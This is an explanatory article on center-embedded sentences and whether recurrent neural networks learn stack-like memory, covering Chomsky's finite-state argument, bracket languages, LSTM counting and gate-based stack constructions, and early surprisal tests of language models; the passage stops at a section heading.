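# Center-embedded sentences as a test of stack-like structure in recurrent networks

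## What is a center-embedded sentence, and why does reading one call for a stack?

A center-embedded sentence has one clause in the middle of another, so the outer clause breaks off and resumes later. In "The diamond that the thief stole glittered," the clause about the thief interrupts the one about the diamond, putting four words between "diamond" and its verb. Linguists have used such sentences since the 1950s to work out how much memory a grammar needs, and more recently researchers have used them to test neural networks. In *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) asked whether networks trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text learn to keep something like a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. The question is worth asking only if reading center-embedded sentences requires a stack or something that works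 like one.

A relative clause, meaning a clause that describes a noun, can be added to "The water was cold" to specify which water: "The water that the customer drank was cold." "Customer" is also a noun and can take its own relative clause, which gives "The water that the customer that the waiter disliked drank was cold." English grammar sets no limit on this nesting. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, start with a cat that likes to cuddle and add a dog, a mouse, a rat and a snake, one clause each. Every sentence along the way is grammatical, though few people could say at the end who frightened whom. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, write the general pattern as a row of nouns followed by the same number of verbs in reverse order (noun 1, noun 2, noun 3, verb 3, verb 2, verb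 1), so the last verb belongs to the first noun.

The depth of such a sentence is the number of clauses embedded one inside another. "The water was cold" has depth zero, the diamond sentence has depth one, and the longer water sentence has depth two. Researchers count depth differently. Level 1 in Madhusudan and colleagues' benchmark is depth one, but Wilcox and colleagues describe sentences shaped like the diamond one as having "two-layer embedding depth", which is correct only if the main clause counts as a layer.

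The twelve words of the depth-two sentence can be rearranged so that reading them takes almost no memory: "The waiter disliked the customer that drank the water that was cold." Each new clause is added at the end of the sentence, an arrangement linguists call right-branching. The sentence describes the same situation, but the distances between nouns and their verbs change. In the right-branching version, at most one word separates a noun from its verb. In the center-embedded version, nothing separates "waiter" from "disliked", but four words separate "customer" from "drank", and eight separate "water" from "was". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this contrast. In right-branching sentences, the distance from subject to verb stays constant as the sentence gets deeper, whereas in center-embedded ones the outermost pair is the farthest apart and the innermost the closest.

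### The stack, word by word

A stack is a list in which items are added (pushed) and removed (popped) only at the top, like plates in a pile. To read a center-embedded sentence with a stack, a reader pushes each noun when it appears, because it still lacks a verb, and pops a noun whenever a verb arrives.

| Words read | Pushed | Popped | On top afterwards | Underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water | water | – | water | – |
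| that the customer | customer | – | customer | water |
| that the waiter | waiter | – | waiter | customer, water |
| disliked | – | waiter | customer | water |
| drank | – | customer | water | – |
| was cold | – | water | – | – |

Each verb takes the noun on top of the stack as its subject and removes that noun. The noun underneath is the verb's object. "Disliked" removes the waiter and uncovers the customer, whom the waiter disliked. "Drank" removes the customer and uncovers the water.

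The word "drank" best shows what the memory has to do. The sentence has three places for a verb: right after "waiter", right after "disliked", and just before "cold". A reader who has met "water" and "customer" already has reason to expect "drank", since customers drink water, but the verb fits only in the second place, where the customer is on top of the stack and the water is below. In the first place, the waiter is on top with the customer beneath, so "drank" would mean that the waiter drank the customer. In the third place, only the water is left, so the water would be doing the drinking. Wilcox and colleagues describe the reader's task as suppressing the expectation of "drank" during the waiter's clause and recovering it once that clause closes. Grammar alone would allow the waiter to drink the customer, so a test of this kind needs nouns and verbs whose meanings show which belong together.

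"Water" goes onto the stack first and comes off last, so this order is called first-in-last-out or, equivalently, last-in-first-out. An inner clause has to finish before the outer one can resume, so the last noun to go onto the stack must get its verb first. Brackets in algebra close in this order for the same reason.

### Nested order and crossing order

Some languages do not work this way. A list can also be stored in a queue, from which items leave in the order they arrived. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) describe a stack as suited to nested sequences and a queue as suited to sequences in which the links between the first and second members of each pair cross.

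Dutch has sentences with crossing dependencies, and *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Yadav, Frank and colleagues, 2025) compares one of them with its German equivalent. Both mean "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim", and both name Hans, Peter and the children in that order before putting three verbs at the end. The German verbs are "schwimmen helfen sehen" (swim help see), so the first verb goes with the last noun, the children. The Dutch verbs are "zien helpen zwemmen" (see help swim), so the first verb goes with the first noun, Hans.

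A stack fails at the first Dutch verb. "Zien" goes with Hans, and Hans is at the bottom of the stack, under Peter and the children. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that a second stack would solve the problem, because moving the contents of one stack into another reverses their order. A queue returns items in Dutch order, but to get German order from it, one has to step through from the front to find the last item, then start again from the front to find the one before it, and so on. This is slower but it works, so "needs a stack" is only loosely true. Reading nested sentences requires a memory that can return items in reverse order, and a stack is the simplest design that does so.

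In Dutch the crossing shows up only in the meaning. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018), in *Parsing Beyond CFG*, note that most of the nouns and verbs can be interchanged, which changes the meaning but leaves the sentence grammatical. Swiss German also marks the pairing on the nouns. In "mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche", "we helped Hans paint the house", the verb for "help" requires its object in the dative case, "em Hans", whereas the verb for "let" would have required the accusative, "de Hans". For *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (1985), Shieber interviewed four native speakers separately about 62 clauses. They rejected clauses with a noun in the wrong case, including clauses with three verbs in crossing order, and agreed on the vast majority of the examples. Shieber conceded that this was not a controlled experiment.

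### Chomsky's argument

A stack can handle nested sentences, but that doesn't show that they need one. A simpler candidate is a finite-state device, which has a fixed number of internal states, moves from one to another with each word, and keeps no other record of earlier words. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Noam Chomsky argued that no such device can produce all and only the sentences of English.

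His argument uses pairs of words in which changing the first forces a change to the second. In "The keys that the man that the dogs follow owns are missing," each noun may be singular or plural, and its verb must agree with it. Three nouns with two forms each make eight possible openings, from "The key that the man that the dog" to "The keys that the men that the dogs", and each opening needs its own sequence of verbs. If two of these openings left the device in the same state, it would accept the same endings after both, including some that are ungrammatical after one of them. So the device needs at least eight states. In general, *m* such pairs, with all the first members before all the second members, need at least 2^*m* states, so ten pairs need at least 1,024. A device with a fixed number of states will therefore get some sentences wrong once they contain enough of these pairs.

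English has an unlimited number of center-embedded sentences. "If" pairs with "then", "either" pairs with "or", and "the man" takes "is" where "the men" would take "are". A whole sentence can fit between the two parts of each pair, and that sentence may contain pairs of its own, as in "If either the cook or the waiter is late, then we open at noon." Chomsky concluded that "English is not a finite-state language".

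A sentence can grow without limit and still not need a stack. The simplest finite-state device can produce Levinson's (2013) example, a "very very very … big ship", at any length, because one "very" has no bearing on the next. Right-branching sentences can grow in the same way. But in a center-embedded sentence, each extra clause adds one more noun whose verb has yet to come.

Chomsky then turned to a stronger model, phrase-structure grammar, which builds sentences by replacing symbols with strings of symbols. Two rules are enough for a nested pattern. One replaces Z with *ab*, and the other replaces Z with *a*Z*b*. Using the second rule twice and then the first gives *aaabbb*. Each use of the second rule adds an *a* and its matching *b* with room between them for more symbols, just as a writer opens a clause to insert another. Linguists call the languages of such grammars context-free, and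 Cotterell and colleagues explain that a finite-state device with one stack can recognize them. Chomsky also described a language with the crossing pattern, in which the second half of every string repeats the first half in the same order, and which such grammars cannot generate. In 1956 he did not know whether any actual language went beyond phrase structure in this way, but Shieber later used the Swiss German clauses to prove that one does.

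### Counting and matching

If *a* stands for each noun and *b* for each verb, the water sentence becomes *aaabbb*. This follows the pattern *aⁿbⁿ*, in which some number of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s. Checking this pattern takes only a counter that goes up by one for each noun, goes down by one for each verb, and must end at zero. For the water sentence, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

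A finite-state device cannot even count the nouns if *n* has no upper limit. Buttery (2018) proves this formally in *Formal Models of Language*. When a device with ten states reads ten nouns, it is in some state at eleven points, counting the start, so it must be in the same state at least twice. Suppose it is in the same state after three nouns and after seven. It will then process whatever follows in the same way from either point. If it accepts ten nouns followed by ten verbs, it will therefore also accept the string with the four nouns in between removed, which has six nouns and ten verbs.

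Buttery warns that nested clauses do not, on their own, show that English is not finite-state, because a finite-state language can contain a pattern that is not. For example, a device that accepts any number of nouns followed by any number of verbs needs only a few states, yet it accepts every string of the form *aⁿbⁿ*. The proof therefore keeps only the English sentences that fit a finite-state template: "the" and a noun, then any number of repetitions of "that the" and a noun, then any number of verbs. If English were finite-state, the remaining sentences would also form a finite-state language. But they form the pattern *aⁿbⁿ*, which is not finite-state, so English is not finite-state either.

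A counter is still not enough to read the water sentence properly. If two of the verbs are swapped, giving "The water that the customer that the waiter drank disliked was cold", the count is the same: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Wilcox and colleagues stress that equal numbers of nouns and verbs are not enough, since each verb has to fit its own subject and object. Matching them requires a record of which nouns are open and in what order, which takes far more memory than a count. With at most three nouns open at a time, a counter needs four values, from zero to three. A memory that also records whether each open noun is singular or plural needs fifteen: one for when nothing is open, two for a single noun, four for two nouns and eight for three. With at most ten nouns open, the counter needs 11 values and the other memory needs 2,047.

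A counter would be enough to explain how a network detects that a sentence is one verb short. To provide evidence of anything like a stack, a test has to show that the network is sensitive to the order of the verbs.

All these impossibility results depend on nesting having no limit. If there is a maximum depth, whether three or a hundred, a finite-state device with enough states can handle every sentence up to that depth. *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules* credits Chomsky with a 1959 procedure for building such a device for any fixed degree of center embedding. A limit is plausible, since people seldom nest clauses more than three deep. Chomsky argued in 1956 that a limit would make a finite-state grammar possible, but that the grammar would be too complicated to be of much use or interest. Shieber, who met the same objection in the Swiss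 German case, thought it would lead to proofs that natural languages are "regular, nay, finite", where "regular" means finite-state.

This seems a fair defense of grammatical theory, but the objection is stronger when applied to experiments, because every experiment stops at some depth. No test can establish that a system has an unlimited stack, and no physical machine has one, since its memory is finite. A test can establish whether the system retrieves the nouns in the right order at the depths tested, and how quickly performance falls as depth increases.

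### Recurrent networks and surprisal

The systems tested are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities for its words and the probability that it ends where it does. Training adjusts the model on a large amount of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The text has no labels marking the clauses or matching nouns to verbs. If the model develops something like a stack, that is because a stack helped it predict the next word.

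A recurrent network is a language model that reads one word at a time. Between words it keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand, called the hidden state. It combines each new word with the old hidden state to produce a new one, which it uses to compute probabilities for the next word. It cannot look back at earlier words. Wilcox and colleagues mainly tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory cells keep, add and output.

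To see what such a network expects, researchers measure surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | hidden state before the word)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. Psycholinguists used surprisal well before anyone applied it to these tests, because it helps predict how long people take to read a word.

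Suppose that a network has read "The water that the customer that the waiter" and gives "drank" a probability of 1/1,024, or 1/2¹⁰, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. After the network reads "disliked", the probability of "drank" rises to 1/8, a surprisal of 3 bits. The drop of 7 bits means that the word has become 2⁷, or 128, times as probable. A stack should produce this pattern, with "drank" improbable as the first verb and probable as the second. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, researchers can also add the surprisals of several verbs and compare the totals for two versions of a sentence.

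In the formula, only the hidden state represents the earlier part of the sentence. If "drank" is improbable after "waiter" but probable one word later, then that fixed-length list of numbers must encode what changed, which is that the waiter now has a verb and the customer still does not.

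## Can a recurrent network keep a stack in its hidden state?

A stack grows and shrinks, but the hidden state of a recurrent network is a list of numbers whose length never changes. Some setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might still make the hidden state work as a stack. Theorists can study this by choosing the weights by hand and proving what the network then does. Finding out whether training on text ever produces such weights takes experiments. Even a network with plenty of capacity for a stack may learn to store something cruder that predicts the next word almost as well.

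### A stack in the digits of one number

In principle, a stack of any height can be stored in a single number. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, give a rule for two types of item. Pushing an item halves the number, then adds 1/2 if the item is of the second type. Popping it doubles the number, then subtracts 1 if the item was of the second type. In binary, halving shifts every digit one place to the right and frees the first place after the point for the new item.

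The rule applies to sentences of the kind Chomsky discussed, such as "The keys that the man that the dogs follow owns are missing." Singular nouns are the first type and plural nouns are the second.

| Word read | Operation | Number in binary | Number in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | push plural | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| man | push singular | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| dogs | push plural | 0.101 | 0.625 |
| follow | pop plural | 0.01 | 0.25 |
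| owns | pop singular | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| are | pop plural | 0 | 0 |

After "dogs", the digits 1, 0, 1 stand for a plural, a singular and a plural noun, from the top of the stack to the bottom. The top noun is plural when the number is at least 1/2, so one comparison determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Under the simple rule, pushing a singular noun onto an empty stack leaves the number at zero, so the stack still looks empty. Korsky and Berwick's full version avoids this by writing the number in base five and using only the digits 2 and 4 for items, so an empty place never looks like a noun. They prove that a recurrent network with six hidden units can use this method to recognize well-nested brackets at any depth.

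The proof assumes that the network can store numbers with unlimited digits. Each push uses up another digit, but a computer gives each number a fixed number of bits. Each pop doubles the stored number, which also doubles any error in it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, calculate that a similar scheme from an older proof can push roughly 15 zeros before an ordinary 32-bit number runs out of precision. They also doubt that training would find such a delicate arrangement of weights.

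If each of *d* units stores *p* bits, the network can be in at most 2^(*dp*) different states. This number is fixed, however large, so the network is a finite-state device. Korsky and Berwick prove that, at finite precision, two common kinds of recurrent network can recognize exactly the languages that finite-state devices can. No real network can therefore hold an unlimited stack. The open question is how deep a stack a network of ordinary size can hold, and in what form.

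### Counting with an LSTM

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from word to word. The cell state, *c*, is its storage. The hidden state, *h*, is the part of that storage that the network can use at the moment, both to predict the next word and to set its gates. When the network reads word *x* at time *t*, it computes six things:

| Quantity | Equation | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁hₜ₋₁ + U₁xₜ + b₁) | how much of each old cell value to keep |
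| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂hₜ₋₁ + U₂xₜ + b₂) | how much new material to add to each cell |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃hₜ₋₁ + U₃xₜ + b₃) | how much of each cell to reveal |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W₄hₜ₋₁ + U₄xₜ + b₄) | the new material itself |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | old values kept plus new material added |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | the revealed part of the cell state |

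The *W*s, *U*s and *b*s are weights. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, tanh does the same between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Large positive or negative inputs push σ close to 1 or 0, so a gate can be almost fully open or shut.

The fifth equation lets a single cell count. If the cell's forget and input gates are both 1, the equation reduces to cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ, so the cell adds the candidate to its previous value. If the weights make the candidate +1 for every *a* and −1 for every *b*, the cell's values over the string *aaabbb* are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Setting the input gate to 0 and keeping the forget gate at 1 preserves the count through irrelevant words, and setting both gates to 0 resets it. The output gate passes the cell's value to the hidden state, so the network can detect when the count reaches zero.

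The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplification of the LSTM, can't do this. It has one gate where the LSTM has separate forget and input gates, and its new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. A GRU can still store a limited count between −1 and 1, but the steps get smaller as the count grows. Simple recurrent networks, which have no gates and pass their whole state through tanh at every word, have the same limitation.

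Weiss and colleagues tested whether networks would learn the counting solution through training. They trained one-layer networks with ten units to accept *aⁿbⁿ* strings and reject others, with *n* up to 100. The LSTM worked up to about *n* = 256, beyond which it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one extra *b*. The GRU failed within the training range, accepting strings with one extra *b* once *n* passed 38 and with two extra once *n* passed 97. On 1,000 test strings with *n* up to 200 and counts off by at most two letters, the LSTM classified every string correctly and the GRU classified 87% correctly.

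The researchers' plots of the LSTM's cells clearly showed a counter. On a string of 1,000 *a*'s and 1,000 *b*'s, the network gave the wrong answer, but its cells still rose and then fell as expected. The errors came from gates that weren't quite fully open. If a cell goes up by 0.99 for each *a* but down by only 0.98 for each *b*, it will be off by one unit after 100 pairs.

How far a network can count also depends on its training data. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained LSTMs on the same language with different mixtures of short and long strings, ten times for each mixture. Networks often generalized best when all lengths were equally common, or when very short and very long strings were the most common. Extra hidden units made the results more stable across runs but didn't necessarily help the networks count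 further.

### Why counting is not a stack

Weiss and colleagues' LSTM learned *aⁿbⁿ*, which no finite-state device can recognize for unlimited *n*, but this does not show that the network keeps a stack. Their LSTM also learned *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, in which three letters occur equally often, and a machine with one stack cannot recognize that language. Two counters are enough to recognize it. One goes up for each *a* and down for each *b*, and the other goes up for each *b* and down for each *c*. The LSTM was trained on this language with *n* up to 50 and was accurate to about 100.

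Counters fail where order matters. Weiss and colleagues give the example of palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as *abbxbba*, where the letters after the *x* repeat the earlier ones in reverse. Nouns and verbs in a center-embedded sentence follow the same pattern if each letter stands for a kind of noun before the marker and for its matching verb after it. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible first halves of twenty letters, and each needs its own second half. Two counters that each move by at most one per letter can reach no more than 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of values after twenty letters. Many first halves must therefore leave the machine in the same condition, and it will accept the wrong ending for most of them. Adding counters or internal states only moves the failure to longer strings, because the number of first halves doubles with every letter.

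Brackets give a cleaner version of the same contrast, and most of the later experiments use them. Strings of well-nested brackets form the Dyck languages. A counter is enough for one type of bracket, but with two types the network has to remember the type and order of all the brackets still open. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be built by intersecting a Dyck language with a finite-state language and relabeling the symbols, so theorists treat two bracket types as a stand-in for nested grammar in general.

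### A stack built from gates

Nesting in real sentences is shallow, so a network doesn't need an unlimited stack to handle them. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, defined a bracket language with limited nesting. Dyck-(*k*,*m*) contains every well-nested string of *k* types of bracket in which no more than *m* brackets are open at once. An opening bracket represents a noun whose verb hasn't appeared yet. In "The water that the customer that the waiter disliked drank was cold", three nouns still lack verbs after "waiter", so *m* must be at least 3. The value of *k* depends on how much the network has to remember about each noun. Two types are enough to record singular and plural, while a separate type for each noun would require thousands.

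Hewitt and colleagues asked what a network needs to generate this language. By their definition, a network generates the language if, at every point in a string, it gives each permitted next symbol at least some threshold probability and each forbidden symbol less than that threshold. This definition suits language models, which predict the next symbol rather than classify finished strings.

Because the depth is limited, a finite-state device can keep track of the open brackets with one state for each possible list of them. A standard method of turning such a device into a network needs about *k*^(*m*+1) hidden units for *k* bracket types and a maximum depth of *m*. For 100,000 types and a depth of three, that is 10²⁰ units, too many to build.

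Their own design divides the LSTM's cell state into *m* slots, each with enough units to record one bracket. The network fills the slots in order, starting with slot 1 at the bottom of the stack. The whole stack stays in the cell state, but the output gate passes only the top item to the hidden state. The network computes its gates from the hidden state, so it can locate the top of the stack from the position of the one visible slot.

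To push a bracket, the network puts the new symbol in every slot of the candidate. The input gate is open only for the slot just above the visible one, so only that slot stores the symbol. The forget gate is fully open, which preserves everything underneath. To pop a bracket, the forget gate closes for the top slot and the empty slots above it, which erases the top item, and the input gate stays closed so that nothing replaces it. The output gate then reveals the slot below.

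Here is the whole process for three nested pairs of brackets, each of a different type, with a cell state of three slots. The round, curly and angle brackets could stand for the water, the customer and the waiter.

| Symbol read | Input gate open | Forget gate shut | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | slot 1 | – | ( | – | – | ( |
| { | slot 2 | – | ( | { | – | { |
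| ⟨ | slot 3 | – | ( | { | ⟨ | ⟨ |
| ⟩ | – | slot 3 | ( | { | – | { |
| } | – | slots 2–3 | ( | – | – | ( |
| ) | – | slots 1–3 | – | – | – | nothing |

The simplest way to record the brackets is to give each type its own unit in every slot. With three types, a round bracket is 100, a curly one 010 and an angle one 001. After the third symbol, the cell state is 100 010 001. The hidden state is about 0.76 in the last unit, because the LSTM passes the cell value of 1 through tanh, and zero everywhere else.

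The next symbol is then easy to predict. A closing bracket gets a high probability only if its type matches the visible slot. The string may end only if nothing is visible, and a new bracket may open only if slot *m* is empty. When the angle bracket is on top, a closing curly bracket is improbable even though a curly bracket is open underneath, just as "drank" should be improbable while the waiter still lacks a verb.

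With one unit per type, a network with 100,000 types and three slots would need 300,000 units. Hewitt and colleagues reduce this number by writing each type as a binary number, which takes only ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ digits for *k* types (the brackets mean rounding up). But the network reads its memory by taking weighted sums, which can confuse types stored as plain binary codes. If the types are 00, 01, 10 and 11, a sum that detects 01 by its second digit gives 11 the same score. The design therefore stores each code followed by its opposite, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. To detect 01, the network adds the middle two digits, which gives 2 for 01 and at most 1 for any other type. Another ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − 1 units hold constants that lower all the scores, leaving 1 for the correct type and zero or less for the rest.

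Each slot then needs 3⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − 1 units, so a stack of *m* slots needs 3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m*. For *k* = 100,000 types, log₂ *k* is about 16.6, which rounds up to 17, so each slot needs 50 units and a stack of depth three needs 150. A simple recurrent network, which has no gates, can do the same with twice as many units. It computes both a pushed and a popped version of the next stack, then erases the one that doesn't fit the symbol it has just read.

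No design could do much better. There are *k*^*m* ways to open *m* brackets in a row, and by Chomsky's argument about pairs of words, each must leave the network in a different state. A network with *d* units of *p* bits each has 2^(*dp*) states, so *d* must be at least *m* log₂ *k* / *p*. In the example, the network needs about 50 bits of memory. At one bit per unit, it would need at least about 50 units, and the design uses three times that many.

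The proof uses hand-chosen weights and depends on gates that reach exactly 0 and 1. A forget gate that only reaches 0.99 would shrink a stored value to about 37% of its size over 100 words. Still, the proof shows that the fixed length of the hidden state doesn't prevent a recurrent network from keeping a stack of useful depth, even with a vocabulary as large as a real language's.

### What training on nested languages produces

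In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained simple recurrent networks on a grammar with clauses nested inside clauses. According to Suzgun and colleagues' review, he found that different parts of the network came to represent different grammatical structures. Several groups then looked for counting in simple networks, but none of these networks handled longer or more complex strings with high accuracy. In 2001 Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber had more success with LSTMs, which learned *aⁿbⁿ*, *aⁿbⁿcⁿ* and a language with one matched pair of runs inside another, *aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ*. The last language is nested, but two counters are enough to recognize it because each run repeats a single letter.

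Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) ran a harder test, with two types of bracket, in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*. They generated a million strings of 100 characters each and trained LSTMs on half of them. Whenever a bracket was about to close, the network had to choose its type, so guessing would be wrong half the time. An LSTM with 50 hidden units was wrong 0.38% of the time.

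Sennhauser and Berwick nevertheless concluded that the networks hadn't learned the rules, for two reasons. First, the number of units needed to keep errors under 5% grew exponentially with nesting depth, whereas they calculated that 50 bits would be enough for a system that followed the rules. Second, the networks generalized poorly to new depths. When trained only on strings with odd depths, networks with ten units made 5.9 times as many errors on even depths as on odd ones. When the unseen depths were a random half, or were all deeper than those in training, the networks did much worse or failed to generalize at all.

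However, one of Sennhauser and Berwick's measurements suggests stack-like memory. They froze a trained LSTM and trained a second network to recover earlier brackets from its internal state. The second network got the type of the fourth-to-last bracket wrong less than 1.8% of the time if that bracket was still open, and 33% of the time if it had already closed. Like a stack, the LSTM was keeping open brackets and losing closed ones. Sennhauser and Berwick interpret this to mean that it had learned which characters matter without learning a general rule for nesting. That seems right for the unseen depths, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a network that merely counts, since a count holds no information about bracket types.

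Other results from the time were just as discouraging. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), none of the recurrent networks learned to recognize strings with two types of bracket, though LSTMs came closest. Jean-Philippe Bernardy had found that LSTMs had more trouble with closing brackets in the middle of a string than at its end, and he took this as a sign that the networks were counting, according to *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021).

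Recurrent networks do better when training and test strings have the same maximum depth. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) reports that LSTMs did almost perfectly on strings with several types of brackets when test strings were no longer than those in training. When depth was limited, they also handled much longer strings.

Hewitt and colleagues got the same result with networks of the size that their formula gives. They used 2, 8, 32 and 128 types of bracket, with a limit of either three or five open at once, so the largest network had 100 hidden units. For the deeper language, the training strings had up to 180 symbols and the test strings had 181 to 360. The researchers counted a prediction as correct when the network gave the right type more than 80% of the probability that it gave to all closing brackets, and they averaged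 accuracy over short and long distances between paired brackets. After 20 million symbols of training, the error was below 10⁻⁴ in every case.

The networks could not have done this by memorizing each possible stack. With 128 types and five open brackets, there are more than 34 billion combinations, and the training data contained 0.03% of them. Only 31% of the combinations in the test strings had occurred in training, and a network that stored each combination as a separate, unrelated state would have had no basis for handling the other 69%. Some part of the hidden state must treat a bracket the same way whatever lies beneath it, as a stack does. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the networks use stack-like operations but didn't look inside the trained networks to check.

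Their test strings were longer than the training strings, but never deeper, because the language doesn't allow it. Networks fail at greater depth. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, separated length from depth by inventing a language closer to English. Each sentence is either a noun followed by a verb, or a noun and a verb with another whole sentence between them. Each verb must agree in number with its noun. The language also has filler words, like adjectives, that make a sentence longer without making it deeper. The researchers trained six kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word, including LSTMs, GRUs, simple networks and some with an explicit stack. They tested the networks on up to ten nested noun-verb pairs, checking whether each network gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong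 one.

All six kinds of network handled more filler than they had seen in training, mostly when there was only one pair. LSTMs trained on the longest and deepest sentences, with at most 16 filler words between a noun and its verb, could handle 32. None of the six kinds mastered deeper nesting than they had seen in training. Networks trained on up to five nested pairs (a depth of four, by the count used for English sentences) didn't systematically get six or more right.

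On sentences that were too deep, LSTMs usually got the innermost verbs right, and those trained on the deepest sentences also did well on the outermost verb, but they did badly on the verbs in between. A stack with too few slots would instead be expected to fail first on the innermost pair, because if five slots were full, a sixth noun would have nowhere to go.

Lakretz and colleagues also disabled the LSTM's units one at a time and found that its performance depended heavily on one of them, unit 23. In sentences with three nested pairs and two fillers between words, this unit alone encoded whether each of the three nouns was singular or plural. The latest noun caused a large change in the unit's value, and earlier nouns caused smaller changes. This resembles Korsky and Berwick's scheme, in which each push moves the older items to less significant digits. It also shares that scheme's weakness,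 since with two nested pairs and twelve fillers between words, the unit no longer separated singular from plural for the outer noun.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) found the same concentration in a few units in a network trained on Italian text rather than an artificial language. They argue that the rarity of deeply nested sentences in ordinary text can't be the cause, because the concentration also appears after training on deep nesting.

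Failure at depths greater than those in training is evidence against a general rule for nesting, but it doesn't rule out a bounded stack. In Hewitt and colleagues' design, every slot has its own gate weights. Training on strings with at most five open brackets at a time wouldn't lead a network to form a sixth slot, and nothing it learned about the first five would carry over. Weiss and colleagues make the same point about counters that spread a count over several units, which a network can't extend to units that weren't used in training. In a programmer's stack, by contrast, the same push instruction works at every level.

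### Newer recurrent designs

Most of this work concerns LSTMs and their relatives from before 2021. Interest in recurrent networks has since revived with state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. These models also carry a fixed-size state from word to word, but they update it with a mostly linear rule that computers can run quickly on long texts. Researchers are again using the bracket languages to test them, though recent results are more informative about counting than about stacks.

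*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports on models trained on strings of 16 brackets of one type and tested on strings of up to 64. A simple recurrent network averaged 98.8% accuracy on the longest strings. Three runs of Mamba scored 96%, 96% and 87%. A counter is enough to handle one type of bracket, so even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence for or against the model keeping a stack. The spread between the Mamba runs suggests that state-space models, like LSTMs, don't reliably learn an exact counter.

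*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) argues that standard bracket tests check whether models can handle nesting but not whether they can restore particular values. It credits Sarrof and colleagues with identifying a way for two-layer state-space models to count without a stack. The paper proposes a test in which a model must return to an earlier value when the input retracts a statement, which a count of open items alone doesn't allow.

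*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses a more demanding test, with 30 types of bracket and up to five open at once. The model trains on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols, and after every symbol it must name the bracket that should close next. Some test strings open several brackets and then repeatedly open and close others inside them, so the model has to remember the types of the outer brackets, as well as how many are open, for a long time. But the maximum depth is the same in training and testing, as it was for Hewitt and colleagues, so a good score would show only that a model can hold a stack of a familiar size for longer.

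### From capacity to language models

The proofs and the results on artificial languages indicate that a recurrent language model of English has ample room for a stack. A stack holding three open nouns drawn from 100,000 types would take up 150 units, a fraction of a hidden state with several hundred or several thousand, though the hidden state also has to record everything else that helps to predict the next word. Lack of space is therefore a poor explanation if such a model fails on a sentence of depth two. The proofs also give no reason to credit success at that depth to a stack rather than to a simpler method that works there.

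English also provides much weaker training in nesting than a bracket language does. Deep nesting is rare in real text, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' training strings repeatedly filled and emptied the stack. A network that learns mostly from shallow sentences has little to gain from a third slot, and perhaps not much from a second. Researchers can test whether it has these slots anyway by giving the trained network center-embedded sentences and measuring its predictions.

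## How did the first center-embedding test of language models work, and what did it find?

In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) gave two LSTMs the start of a center-embedded sentence and let them generate the rest. Some openings had one relative clause, as in "The author who the editor", and needed two verbs. Others had two, as in "The manuscript that the author who the editor", and needed three. The researchers sampled nine endings per opening from each network and judged by hand whether each had the right number of verbs and whether the verbs agreed with their subjects.

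Both networks usually produced the two verbs needed to complete a depth-one opening, but neither reliably produced the three needed at depth two. People also have trouble at depth two. Futrell and colleagues cite unpublished data in which people grammatically completed nearly 100% of the depth-one openings and about 40–60% of the depth-two ones.

A network could pass this test by counting alone. A year later, Wilcox and colleagues gave the same two LSTMs a test that depends on the order of the verbs.

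### The forty items

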